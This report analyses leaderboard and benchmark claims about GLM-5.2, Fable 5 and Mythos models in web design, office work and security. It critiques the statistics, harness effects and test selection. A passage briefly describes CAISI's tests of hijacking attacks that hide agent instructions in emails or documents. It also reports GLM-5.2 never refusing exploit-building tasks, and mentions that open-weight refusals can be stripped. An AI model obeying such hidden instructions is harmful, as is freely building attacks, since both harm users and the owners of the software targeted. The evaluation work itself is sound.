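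### Did templates win it for GLM-5.2?

For *How GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 At Website Design*, Design Arena took screenshots of 1,000 randomly chosen websites made by the two models and grouped them by similarity. GLM-5.2 often reused much the same layout for very different requests, while Fable 5's designs varied more. Design Arena thinks GLM-5.2 won because its templates are better than other models' and avoid clichés such as purple gradients.

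Reusing a layout is a good strategy under this voting format because a visitor sees only one page from each model. The visitor can't tell that GLM-5.2 gave a bakery and a law firm the same layout, though someone who ordered ten websites would notice.

Votes also don't measure how much better the winning page is, so a consistent model can outrank one that is better on average. For example, if every GLM-5.2 page deserved 7 out of 10, while Fable 5's pages deserved 10 in 45% of cases and 6 in the rest, Fable 5 would have the higher average, 7.8. GLM-5.2 would still win 55% of the votes and lead by about 35 rating points.

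Design Arena found that working code matters too. GLM-5.2 used libraries such as chart.js and three.js, which draw charts and 3D scenes, in 21% of sessions, and its win rate was 6 percentage points higher in those sessions. That adds about 0.21 × 6 ≈ 1.3 points to its overall win rate. Design Arena credits styling and icon libraries with another 1.2 points. Together, these gains equal about 17 Elo points, enough to change the order of two closely ranked models.

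The libraries may not have caused the wins. Visitors who ask for a dashboard get chart.js more often than those who ask for a blog, and GLM-5.2 may be better at dashboards. A fairer test would compare pages built for the same request with and without the library.

Design Arena also reports that GLM-5.2 writes longer code to make more elaborate, animated pages. A customer may want that for a landing page, but on a page people use every day, the animation could become annoying long after the vote.

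### Known biases in voting

Arena has found two biases in votes that it collects by turning an ordinary chat into a contest. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates both effects along with the ratings and removes them from its text, vision, search and document rankings. For the left-hand bias, this amounts to adding a bonus b to the lead of whichever model is on the left:

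1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b)/400))

If voters chose the left of two equal models 55% of the time, b would be 35 points. Randomly swapping the sides stops the bias from consistently helping one model, but the votes still contain less information about quality.

Selective entry is harder to correct. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each scored with a standard error of nine points, and publishes only the best score. On average, that score will be about 14 points too high, which is more than the smallest estimate of GLM-5.2's lead on Design Arena. There is no evidence that Z.ai did this, but Doroshenko's log for June 17 lists an unexplained entry called "silo" in first place on Design Arena, with 1,357 points. It may have been an unreleased model under a code name, possibly GLM-5.2.

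The most common worry about such rankings is that voters might reward a confident tone or attractive formatting over a correct answer. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on questions with known answers and found that rankings from paired comparisons strongly agreed with rankings by accuracy. This is good evidence that style doesn't usually overturn a whole ranking. It is weaker evidence about the order of two adjacent models a few points apart, or about rankings of websites, which have no answer key and for which style is part of quality.

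### GDPval-AA: office work with AI judges

Artificial Analysis uses paired comparisons to rank models on office work. Its test, GDPval-AA, has 220 tasks from 44 occupations and nine industries. A model gets reference files, a command line and web access, and produces finished work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

Fable 5 scored 1,783 on this leaderboard, compared with 1,615 for Opus 4.8 and 1,524 for GLM-5.2. Fable 5's 259-point lead over GLM-5.2 means it should win about 82% of their comparisons, far more than on Code Arena. Fable 5's score includes some work by its fallback model, Opus 4.8.

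AI models judge this test instead of human voters. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Gemini 3 Pro judged every pair in the first version, and a rotating panel of three AI models replaced it on June 15. Artificial Analysis says it uses such a panel on its related test, AA-Briefcase, drawing one judge for each comparison from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A Claude judge might prefer Claude's work, but that could not explain the whole gap. If a Claude model judged a third of the pairs and always chose Fable 5, while the other judges were evenly split, Fable 5 would win two-thirds of the time. That win rate corresponds to a 120-point lead, less than half the actual lead.

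A more serious concern is that the AI judges may share a taste. The scale sets human professionals' work at about 1,000, so GLM-5.2's score implies that its work would beat a professional's 95% of the time. In OpenAI's 2025 study of the same tasks, human experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on only about 48% of tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, but the AI judges may also reward polish more than an expert would. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

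The June 15 revision also changed the scale, so Fable 5's score dropped even though the model hadn't become worse. Doroshenko lists it at 1,932 on June 11, and Artificial Analysis had it at 1,818 four days later.

### What votes and automatic tests each miss

One Code Arena user asked for a tool that graphs a function and its derivatives, is "simple and easy to use", and needs no scrolling. A program can check the derivatives and whether the page fits the screen. It can't easily measure whether a student would find the tool simple, but a person can judge that within a minute.

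Another user asked for a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate. A voter may like the board, make six moves and vote for that game without reaching checkmate. An automatic test could try thousands of positions, including rare ones such as a pawn capturing en passant, and find a mistake that almost no voter would see. Voters are just as unlikely to notice a security hole, or code that the next programmer can't maintain.

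This helps explain why GLM-5.2 could beat Opus 4.8 by 34 points on Code Arena but trail it by 20.8 points on NL2Repo, where models build code libraries that have no appearance to judge. The votes are a reasonable starting point for choosing a model to build a landing page, but the tests are a better one for a payment system.

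## Software security tests and the claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos

In late June 2026, several news outlets reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding security flaws in software. They relied mainly on tests by two companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep did not test Mythos, and Graphistry has no Mythos score on record.

### Where the claim came from

The earliest known comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos is in the title of a June 22 report, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). The title plays on an internet joke about cheap substitutes. The report itself compares GLM-5.2 with Opus models in Claude Code. The US order against Mythos 5 was still in force at the time.

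Three days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as "on par with leading U.S. models" in the two tests. The Wall Street Journal went further on June 26 (date from Asokan, 2026, *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*) with the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race", although the article's first paragraph limited the match to "some cybersecurity scenarios". On July 1, Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) cited Semgrep's results as evidence that GLM-5.2 performs in roughly the same range as Mythos.

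Some reports attributed the claim to Z.ai. The Verge did so in its headline, *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*, but the article itself credits "some researchers". Sivesind also writes, without giving a source, that the company claimed wider parity. Z.ai published no security scores for GLM-5.2 at launch, according to CAISI, and placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Its founder, Jie Tang, said that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year, which suggests he didn't think it had one yet.

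In June, a different Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, did claim that its new bug-finding tool, Tulongfeng, was comparable to Mythos. The Journal reported this in the same article, so later writers may have confused the two companies.

### How Semgrep scored the models

Semgrep's test covered one type of access-control flaw, the insecure direct object reference. An application with this flaw returns a record to anyone who requests it by number, without checking whether that person may see it. The flaw is a missing check rather than a suspicious command that a model could search for, so the model has to work out who should have access to what.

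The models searched real open-source applications containing flaws that Semgrep already knew about. Semgrep ranked the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's reports that are real flaws) and recall (the share of the real flaws that the model reports).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Semgrep published both measures when it repeated the test in August. GLM-5.2's figures fit a set of 119 real flaws, of which it found 19 and missed 100, with four false reports. Its precision was 19/23, or 82.6%, and its recall was 19/119, or 16.0%. That gives

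F1 = 2 × 0.826 × 0.160 / (0.826 + 0.160) ≈ 0.268

or 26.8%. An ordinary average of the two would be about 49%. F1 stays much closer to the lower number, so a model can't get a high score by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of, or by reporting everything.

GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 39% in June. If its precision was the same as in August, it found about a quarter of the flaws, not 39% of them.

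### Which Claude model GLM-5.2 beat

These are the main results from June:

| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Pydantic AI | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| "Opus 4.8/4.7" | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably Codex | 20% |

Semgrep's text says that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code by 39% to 32%, but no row of its table contains a 32. The table lists Claude Code at 37% with Opus 4.6 and at 28% in a row with two newer models, and Semgrep doesn't explain whether that row is for one of them or both. The 32% is probably the average of the two results, which is 32.5%. If so, Sivesind's range of "32–37%" for Claude Code runs from that average to the better result and leaves out the worse one. In the table, GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by two points and the row with the newer models by 11.

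The harness made a bigger difference than either lead. Semgrep's own harness lists the places where an application accepts requests and directs the model to them. Opus 4.8 scored 53% with this help, compared with 28% for the mixed row in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 had no such help, but its prompt explained the flaw and suggested a search strategy. Claude Code was given the same prompt but is a different harness, so the test doesn't compare the models alone. Semgrep warned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run.

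### Later runs of the same test

The August results appear in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026):

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 65.6% | 74.1% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36.4% | 80.0% | 23.5% | $0.66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.8% | 82.6% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23.6% | 68.0% | 14.3% | $1.04 |

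GLM-5.2 scored 12 points lower than in June. It found 19 flaws, still slightly more than Opus 4.8's 17 but fewer than Opus 4.7's 28. Semgrep says results on this test vary a lot from run to run. GLM-5.2's price advantage held up best, since it found each flaw for less than a quarter of what Opus 4.8 cost.

In July, Semgrep also ran several models five times each on its hardest application, which has 27 known flaws. According to Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found about four of them (14%) in an average scan. Opus 4.8 found nearly the same flaws every time, while GLM-5.2's findings varied more, so over five scans GLM-5.2 found six different flaws and Opus 4.8 found four.

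Semgrep used the same runs to check whether the models understood the flaws or just recognized familiar code. After it fixed each flaw that a model had reported and scanned again, the models no longer reported those flaws. When it renamed the variables without changing what the code did, GLM-5.2 still found most of the flaws. Its findings therefore seem to reflect reasoning about access.

However, all five models missed the same 19 of the 27 flaws, and together they found only one more than the best single model. A system like Fugu would gain little from combining them on this application.

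GLM-5.2 also did worse on another kind of flaw in the same application. Its coverage over repeated scans was 5.6% for server-side request forgery, in which a server sends requests that it should refuse, compared with 22% for the previous kind of flaw.

### Graphistry's investigation tasks

Graphistry tested how well models investigate security incidents, which is a different skill from finding flaws in code. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, the best result for an open-weight model, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). An unspecified version of Claude Opus solved 35 in Louie.ai, Graphistry's own harness.

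The scores work out to 47.5% and 59.3%. With only 59 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about nine points if the errors are independent, so the 12-point gap could be due to chance. It could also come from the harness. GLM-5.2 tied some other closed-model setups, which supports Axios' phrase "on par with leading U.S. models" if "leading U.S. models" means Opus and GPT rather than Mythos.

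### XBOW's comparison with Mythos Preview

XBOW, a company that uses AI to test websites for security flaws, compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* concludes that GLM-5.2 is not the next Mythos. Mythos was stronger, in some cases by a meaningful margin, and GLM-5.2 performed like a strong closed model from several months earlier. CAISI reached a similar conclusion in its July tests, which put GLM-5.2's security skills near those of Opus 4.6.

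The Mythos model XBOW tested was Mythos Preview (XBOW, *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report*, 2026). XBOW uses vulnerable versions of open-source web applications in which it once found real flaws. The model has to find those flaws again. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that a model passes only if it also demonstrates a working exploit within 80 actions.

In the comparison with GLM-5.2, the models mostly worked from outside the application, without its source code. This should have helped GLM-5.2, because reading source code is Mythos Preview's greatest strength. In Ziegler's tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 without the code and 55% fewer with it.

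Mythos Preview doesn't win at every budget, though. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the cases, slightly more than Mythos Preview, which was more effective over shorter runs. GLM-5.2 was attractive mainly at the lowest budgets, where it started producing results for less money. An attacker with many possible targets may care more about that low starting cost than about which model is strongest.

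XBOW, Semgrep and Graphistry all reported that the software directing a model's work matters a great deal. All three sell such software, which is a reason for caution, but Tencent's results on CyberGym, a larger public benchmark, also suggest this.

### Finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw

The late-June reports often treated security skill as one ability. The tests measure at least three:

| Stage | What counts as success | Test |
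|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model reports a real flaw in the code | Semgrep's |
| Confirming | The model makes a known flaw cause a detectable error | CyberGym |
| Exploiting | The model uses a flaw to gain some control over the software | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |

XBOW's test covers all three stages for web applications, but it gives one pass or fail at the end.

A crash doesn't always lead to a confirmed new flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes an experiment in which CyberGym's researchers had AI agents search freely for new flaws in software that already had fixes for the known ones. The agents produced 759 crashes, but only 35 still occurred in the latest versions. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed nine distinct, previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

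A model can also be good at confirming flaws and poor at exploiting them. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 80.0 on CyberGym, within four points of Mythos 5. But when the US and UK AI safety institutes tested it on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, managed this on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

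thezvi, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, bases his objection to the Journal's headline on this distinction. He accepts that GLM-5.2 can identify most of the flaws Mythos can, if somebody points it at the right part of the code. In his view, Mythos is special because it finds flaws without such guidance and combines several of them into a working attack. He ran no test of his own, but other evidence supports him on exploitation. jc-aiwiki (2026) summarizes an Epoch AI analysis of about 15 security benchmarks, most of them about building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

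Few benchmarks cleanly measure unguided searching, so there is less evidence on it. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* included short technical tasks, multi-stage scenarios and open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks, some of which required it to build an exploit in several steps. These results show that it has some skill at exploitation, but not how it compares with Mythos.

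### Z.ai's own claim in August

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published scores that put it ahead of Anthropic's best model on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
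|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, labels the last column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but KrASIA and DeepLearning.AI attribute the scores to Mythos 5. They are almost certainly right. Fable 5 performs about as well on security work as its fallback model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Opus 4.8 scores only 78.1 on CyberGym and 40.0 on ExploitBench. The column's ExploitBench score, 78.0, also matches the one The Decoder reports Anthropic published for Mythos 5. Z.ai's label makes Anthropic's public model look far better at building exploits than it is.

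CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points is about ten tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507) ≈ 0.0093

or 0.93 points, and for Mythos 5 it is 0.95. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 points, nearly twice the lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 60% of the time.

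Even if both models attempted the same tasks, a ten-task lead would reach two standard errors only if their results differed on about 25 tasks or fewer. GLM-5.3 failed about 234 tasks and Mythos 5 about 244, so nearly all of their failures would have to be on the same tasks.

The test settings raise more doubt. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once in Claude Code, at maximum effort and with no time limit. It blocked most internet access and removed the projects' version histories so that the model couldn't look up the fixes. Z.ai describes no such run for Mythos 5 in its notes, and it probably copied that model's score from Anthropic.

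The notes also don't include the CyberGym level Z.ai used. The four levels differ in how much information the model gets about the flaw. In noze's example, the same older model solved 3.5% of the tasks when given the least information and 17.1% when given the most.

Tencent's security lab showed how much the harness matters by running GLM models in Atuin, its own system of cooperating agents:

| Model | Z.ai's score | Tencent's score |
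|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7 | 84.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 84.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | – |

The GLM-5.1 result comes from Tencent (2026) and the GLM-5.2 result from Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026). Atuin added 15.3 points to GLM-5.1's score, more than 20 times GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5. With Atuin, GLM-5.2 scored one point higher than Mythos 5's published score in July, four weeks before Z.ai's announcement.

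Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 added 8.5 points in Z.ai's results but only 0.8 in Tencent's. Atuin may make up for the older model's weaknesses, or the remaining tasks may be too hard for either model. Epoch AI already considered CyberGym close to saturated for Mythos Preview. The software vulnerabilities in the benchmark became public between 2017 and April 2025, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

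Mythos 5 is clearly ahead on exploitation. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each step toward control. Mythos 5's 23.6-point lead would have a standard error of only about ten points even if every task were scored all or nothing. GLM-5.3 solved fewer of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two.

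According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench but found slightly fewer flaws than GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's August test.

### Fugu-Cyber and Mythos

Sakana did compare Fugu-Cyber with a Mythos model, and Fugu-Cyber beat Mythos Preview on CyberGym by 86.9 to 83.1.

If both companies used all 1,507 tasks, the 3.8-point lead is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to result from the benchmark's particular selection of tasks. Fugu-Cyber's lead over Mythos 5 would be about 2.4 standard errors. But Sakana didn't disclose its test settings, and Tencent gained far more than 3.8 points by changing the harness around GLM-5.1. An orchestrator also has its own way of dividing and checking the work, so Fugu-Cyber's result is more comparable to Atuin's than to a single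 model's in Claude Code.

Sakana's other published score was for writing detection rules, a defensive task. Neither score shows how well Fugu-Cyber can exploit a flaw, the task where Mythos 5 had its largest lead over GLM-5.3.

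## The US government's test of GLM-5.2 against Mythos Preview

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the broadest known test of GLM-5.2 against a Mythos model. Mythos Preview scored higher on eight of the nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, three weeks after the Wall Street Journal's headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity.

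| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Mythos lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Security | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 | 25 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Security | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 26.3 | 6.5 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38.4 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
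| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The ± figures are CAISI's standard errors. The last column shows each lead divided by the standard error of the difference, assuming independent errors. Mythos Preview is far ahead on the four security and software tests and probably ahead on FrontierScience. Chance could explain which model leads on the other four.

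### The large gaps

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a program to read a hidden piece of text. CAISI built CTF Archive Diamond from 285 difficult challenges on a training site run by Arizona State University. Mythos Preview solved about 187 of them and GLM-5.2 about 112. GPT-5.5 beat both with about 201, although it trailed Mythos Preview by 16.5 points on ExploitBench.

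In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, using the original code as a guide. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI wrote the benchmark and hasn't published it, so its tasks are very unlikely to be in the models' training data. This is the test on which GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as GLM-5.2.

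ExploitBench tests whether a model can attack Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed code and the patch. CAISI checked for 16 levels of success, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and reported the share each model reached.

The published error bars for this test are probably too small. They match what the usual formula gives if 41 flaws, 16 levels and three runs count as 1,968 independent results. But an attack that reaches the top level has usually passed several lower ones, so the results aren't independent. Even if each flaw counts as a single all-or-nothing result, Mythos Preview still leads by 3.6 standard errors.

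### GLM-5.2's only win

SMT 2025 has 58 problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament. GLM-5.2's score and error are consistent with 227 correct answers out of 232, or four attempts at every problem. Mythos Preview's are consistent with 38 out of 40, so CAISI probably has results for that model on only part of the test, and it doesn't explain why. One more correct answer from Mythos Preview would have cut GLM-5.2's lead from 2.8 points to 0.3, and two more would have put Mythos Preview ahead.

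The win may also depend on the prompt. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A drop of that size would put GLM-5.2 between 88 and 93 on SMT 2025, below Mythos Preview. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt.

Even a clearly weaker model should win something in a set of nine tests. Suppose it has a 20% chance of outscoring its rival on each test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of losing all nine is

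0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

so it has an 87% chance of at least one win. With 20 tests, the chance is 99%. Real tests overlap, which lowers these figures. If all nine measured exactly the same thing with the same luck, the chance of a win would be only 20%.

Luck could plausibly decide whether GLM-5.2 or Mythos Preview scores higher on GPQA Diamond and each of the three mathematics tests. If the models were equally good on all four, GLM-5.2 would win at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Quoting only SMT 2025 would therefore mislead readers. Quoting only ExploitBench would also mislead them, because Mythos Preview scores 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on that test, but the two are close on most of the science and mathematics tests.

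Counting wins doesn't solve the problem, because a count ignores the margins. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on five of the nine tests. Yet counting GLM-5.2's wins could suggest that GPT-5.5 is the stronger of the two American models, because GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview once and never beat GPT-5.5.

### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning. To check the installation, it ran two tests for which Z.ai had reported scores, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and got matching results. This is good evidence that CAISI didn't accidentally weaken the model, although neither test involves long tasks that require tools.

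CAISI tested the American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without system-level safeguards, which are the filters that companies put around a model. The models still had the refusals that each company had trained into them. The scores therefore show roughly what the models can do, and a customer might get less with the filters on.

All models worked in the same basic harness on the tests that needed tools. On PortBench and CTF Archive, each had a budget of one million weighted tokens per task:

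weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than new input because the harness resends earlier text with every call. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and receives 15 million input tokens, of which 400,000 are new, uses 300,000 + 92,000 + 300,000 = 692,000.

Models given the same token budget can cost different amounts to run. GLM-5.2's output tokens cost less than a fifth as much as Opus 4.8's, so the same money buys more than five times as many. CAISI published results for only one budget, and GLM-5.2 might have done better with a larger one. On ExploitBench, the limit was 300 messages per task.

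CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget. Mythos Preview scored 89.6 in CAISI's test and 93.9 in Anthropic's own. This difference affects comparisons with outside scores more than the ranking of models within CAISI's table.

### A US agency judging a Chinese company

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce. The department also administers most American export controls on technology, so it has a stake in how far ahead American AI appears to be. CAISI regularly evaluates Chinese models. In November 2025, for example, it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time.

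CAISI developed five of the nine tests, so the choice of tests is the most obvious possible source of bias. But leaving those five out doesn't help GLM-5.2, because Mythos Preview leads on the other four and GLM-5.2's only win came on one of CAISI's tests. PortBench is harder to judge because outsiders can't check its tasks.

CAISI also published findings that favored Z.ai, calling GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It tested hijacking attacks, which hide instructions for an AI agent in an email, calendar entry or document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

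The findings on misuse were less favorable to GLM-5.2. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals in any case. These tests didn't include Mythos Preview.

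Security scores from other sources are consistent with CAISI's. Z.ai itself scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4 on ExploitBench, only three points higher than CAISI did. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that even the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's security index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, though some scores on that index come from only a few tests.

A model with a lower score can still be dangerous. In Epoch AI's offline experiments, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome. ExploitBench no longer separates the best models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a score of 100%.

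### Putting nine tests on one scale

CAISI also combined its results into a single measure of ability, using item response theory. Psychologists developed the method for exams, where it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. For a model with ability θ and a question with difficulty δ, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer adjusts θ and δ until the predicted chances best fit the recorded successes and failures.

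The method is useful mainly when models have taken different tests. If two models answer the same questions, this version ranks the one with more correct answers higher. But if one model took an easy test and another took a hard one, their raw scores aren't comparable, and the estimated difficulties correct for that. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall scale, including older benchmarks outside the table of nine. It also estimated a CTF Archive score of about 32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro from a subset of the challenges.

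On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it succeeds ten times for every failure, or 91% of the time. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by √10 ≈ 3.2, which raises a 50% chance to 76%. The same lead is much less visible on a very easy task, where it raises a 99% chance to 99.7%.

That is why tests with high scores can hide a difference in ability. These odds come from the scores in the table:

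| Benchmark | GLM-5.2's odds | Mythos Preview's odds | Ratio | Points on a 400-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 0.72 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 5.6 | 300 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 | 2.8 | 180 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 70 to 1 | 199 to 1 | 2.8 | 180 |

The gap on OTIS AIME is less than one percentage point, yet in terms of odds it is as large as the 14.3-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. It is also far less certain. The OTIS scores fit seven attempts at each of 30 problems, with 207 correct answers for GLM-5.2 and 209 for Mythos Preview, so the whole gap rests on two answers. (These conversions are rough, because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.)

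On the combined scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. On a separate security scale, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 was therefore less far behind in security than overall, although its scores were much further below Mythos Preview's in security than in science. Both can be true because Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier American models in security.

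Using a single scale also means assuming that every task measures the same ability. GLM-5.2 nearly matches Mythos Preview in mathematics but trails far behind in security, and one number can't show both. If every question counts separately, the result also depends far more on CTF Archive's 285 challenges than on the 30 OTIS problems.

### The weights in Artificial Analysis's index

Artificial Analysis's main index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores, and it doesn't estimate the difficulty of each question. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 60 (with Opus 4.8 as its fallback), Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. GLM-5.2 entered the same day at 51, the highest score of any open-weight model. The comparison didn't include Mythos Preview.

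The component scores in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) are enough to reconstruct GLM-5.2's total:

| Test | Weight | GLM-5.2's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20% | 51.2 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 78 | 12.5 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | 27 | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 40 | 4.8 |
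| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 25.1 | 2.0 |
| SciCode | 8% | 50 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 89 | 5.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 71 | 4.3 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 6% | 21 | 1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 4% | 71.9 | 2.9 |

The contributions add up to about 51. The 51.2 for GDPval-AA is GLM-5.2's 1,524 Elo points converted with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000, which Artificial Analysis uses for a related test.

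Leaving out one test can move GLM-5.2's total by several points. Its remaining scores would average 55 without τ³-Bench Banking, where it did badly, and 46 without Terminal-Bench. That nine-point range is as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, though GLM-5.2's ranking might not change, because other models' totals would change too.

About a third of that gap comes from GDPval-AA. Fable 5's Elo of 1,818 converts to a score of 65.9, which gives it a 14.7-point lead. The test has a 20% weight, so that lead adds 2.9 points to Fable 5's index. A tester who distrusted GDPval-AA's AI judges and halved its weight would narrow the gap by about 1.5 points, before redistributing the removed weight among the other tests.

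The index leaves out price. Fable 5 scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 but cost about seven times as much per task, averaging $3.25 against $0.46.

Dropping tests from CAISI's table can also reverse the order of two models. A plain average of all nine tests puts Mythos Preview first with 84.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 82.2. Someone could reasonably drop SWE-bench Verified because it is close to saturated, and ExploitBench because few customers write attacks on browsers. GPT-5.5 would then lead by 88.3 to 87.7. Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 is much harder to reverse. Mythos Preview stays 0.1 points ahead even if the average includes only the three mathematics tests.

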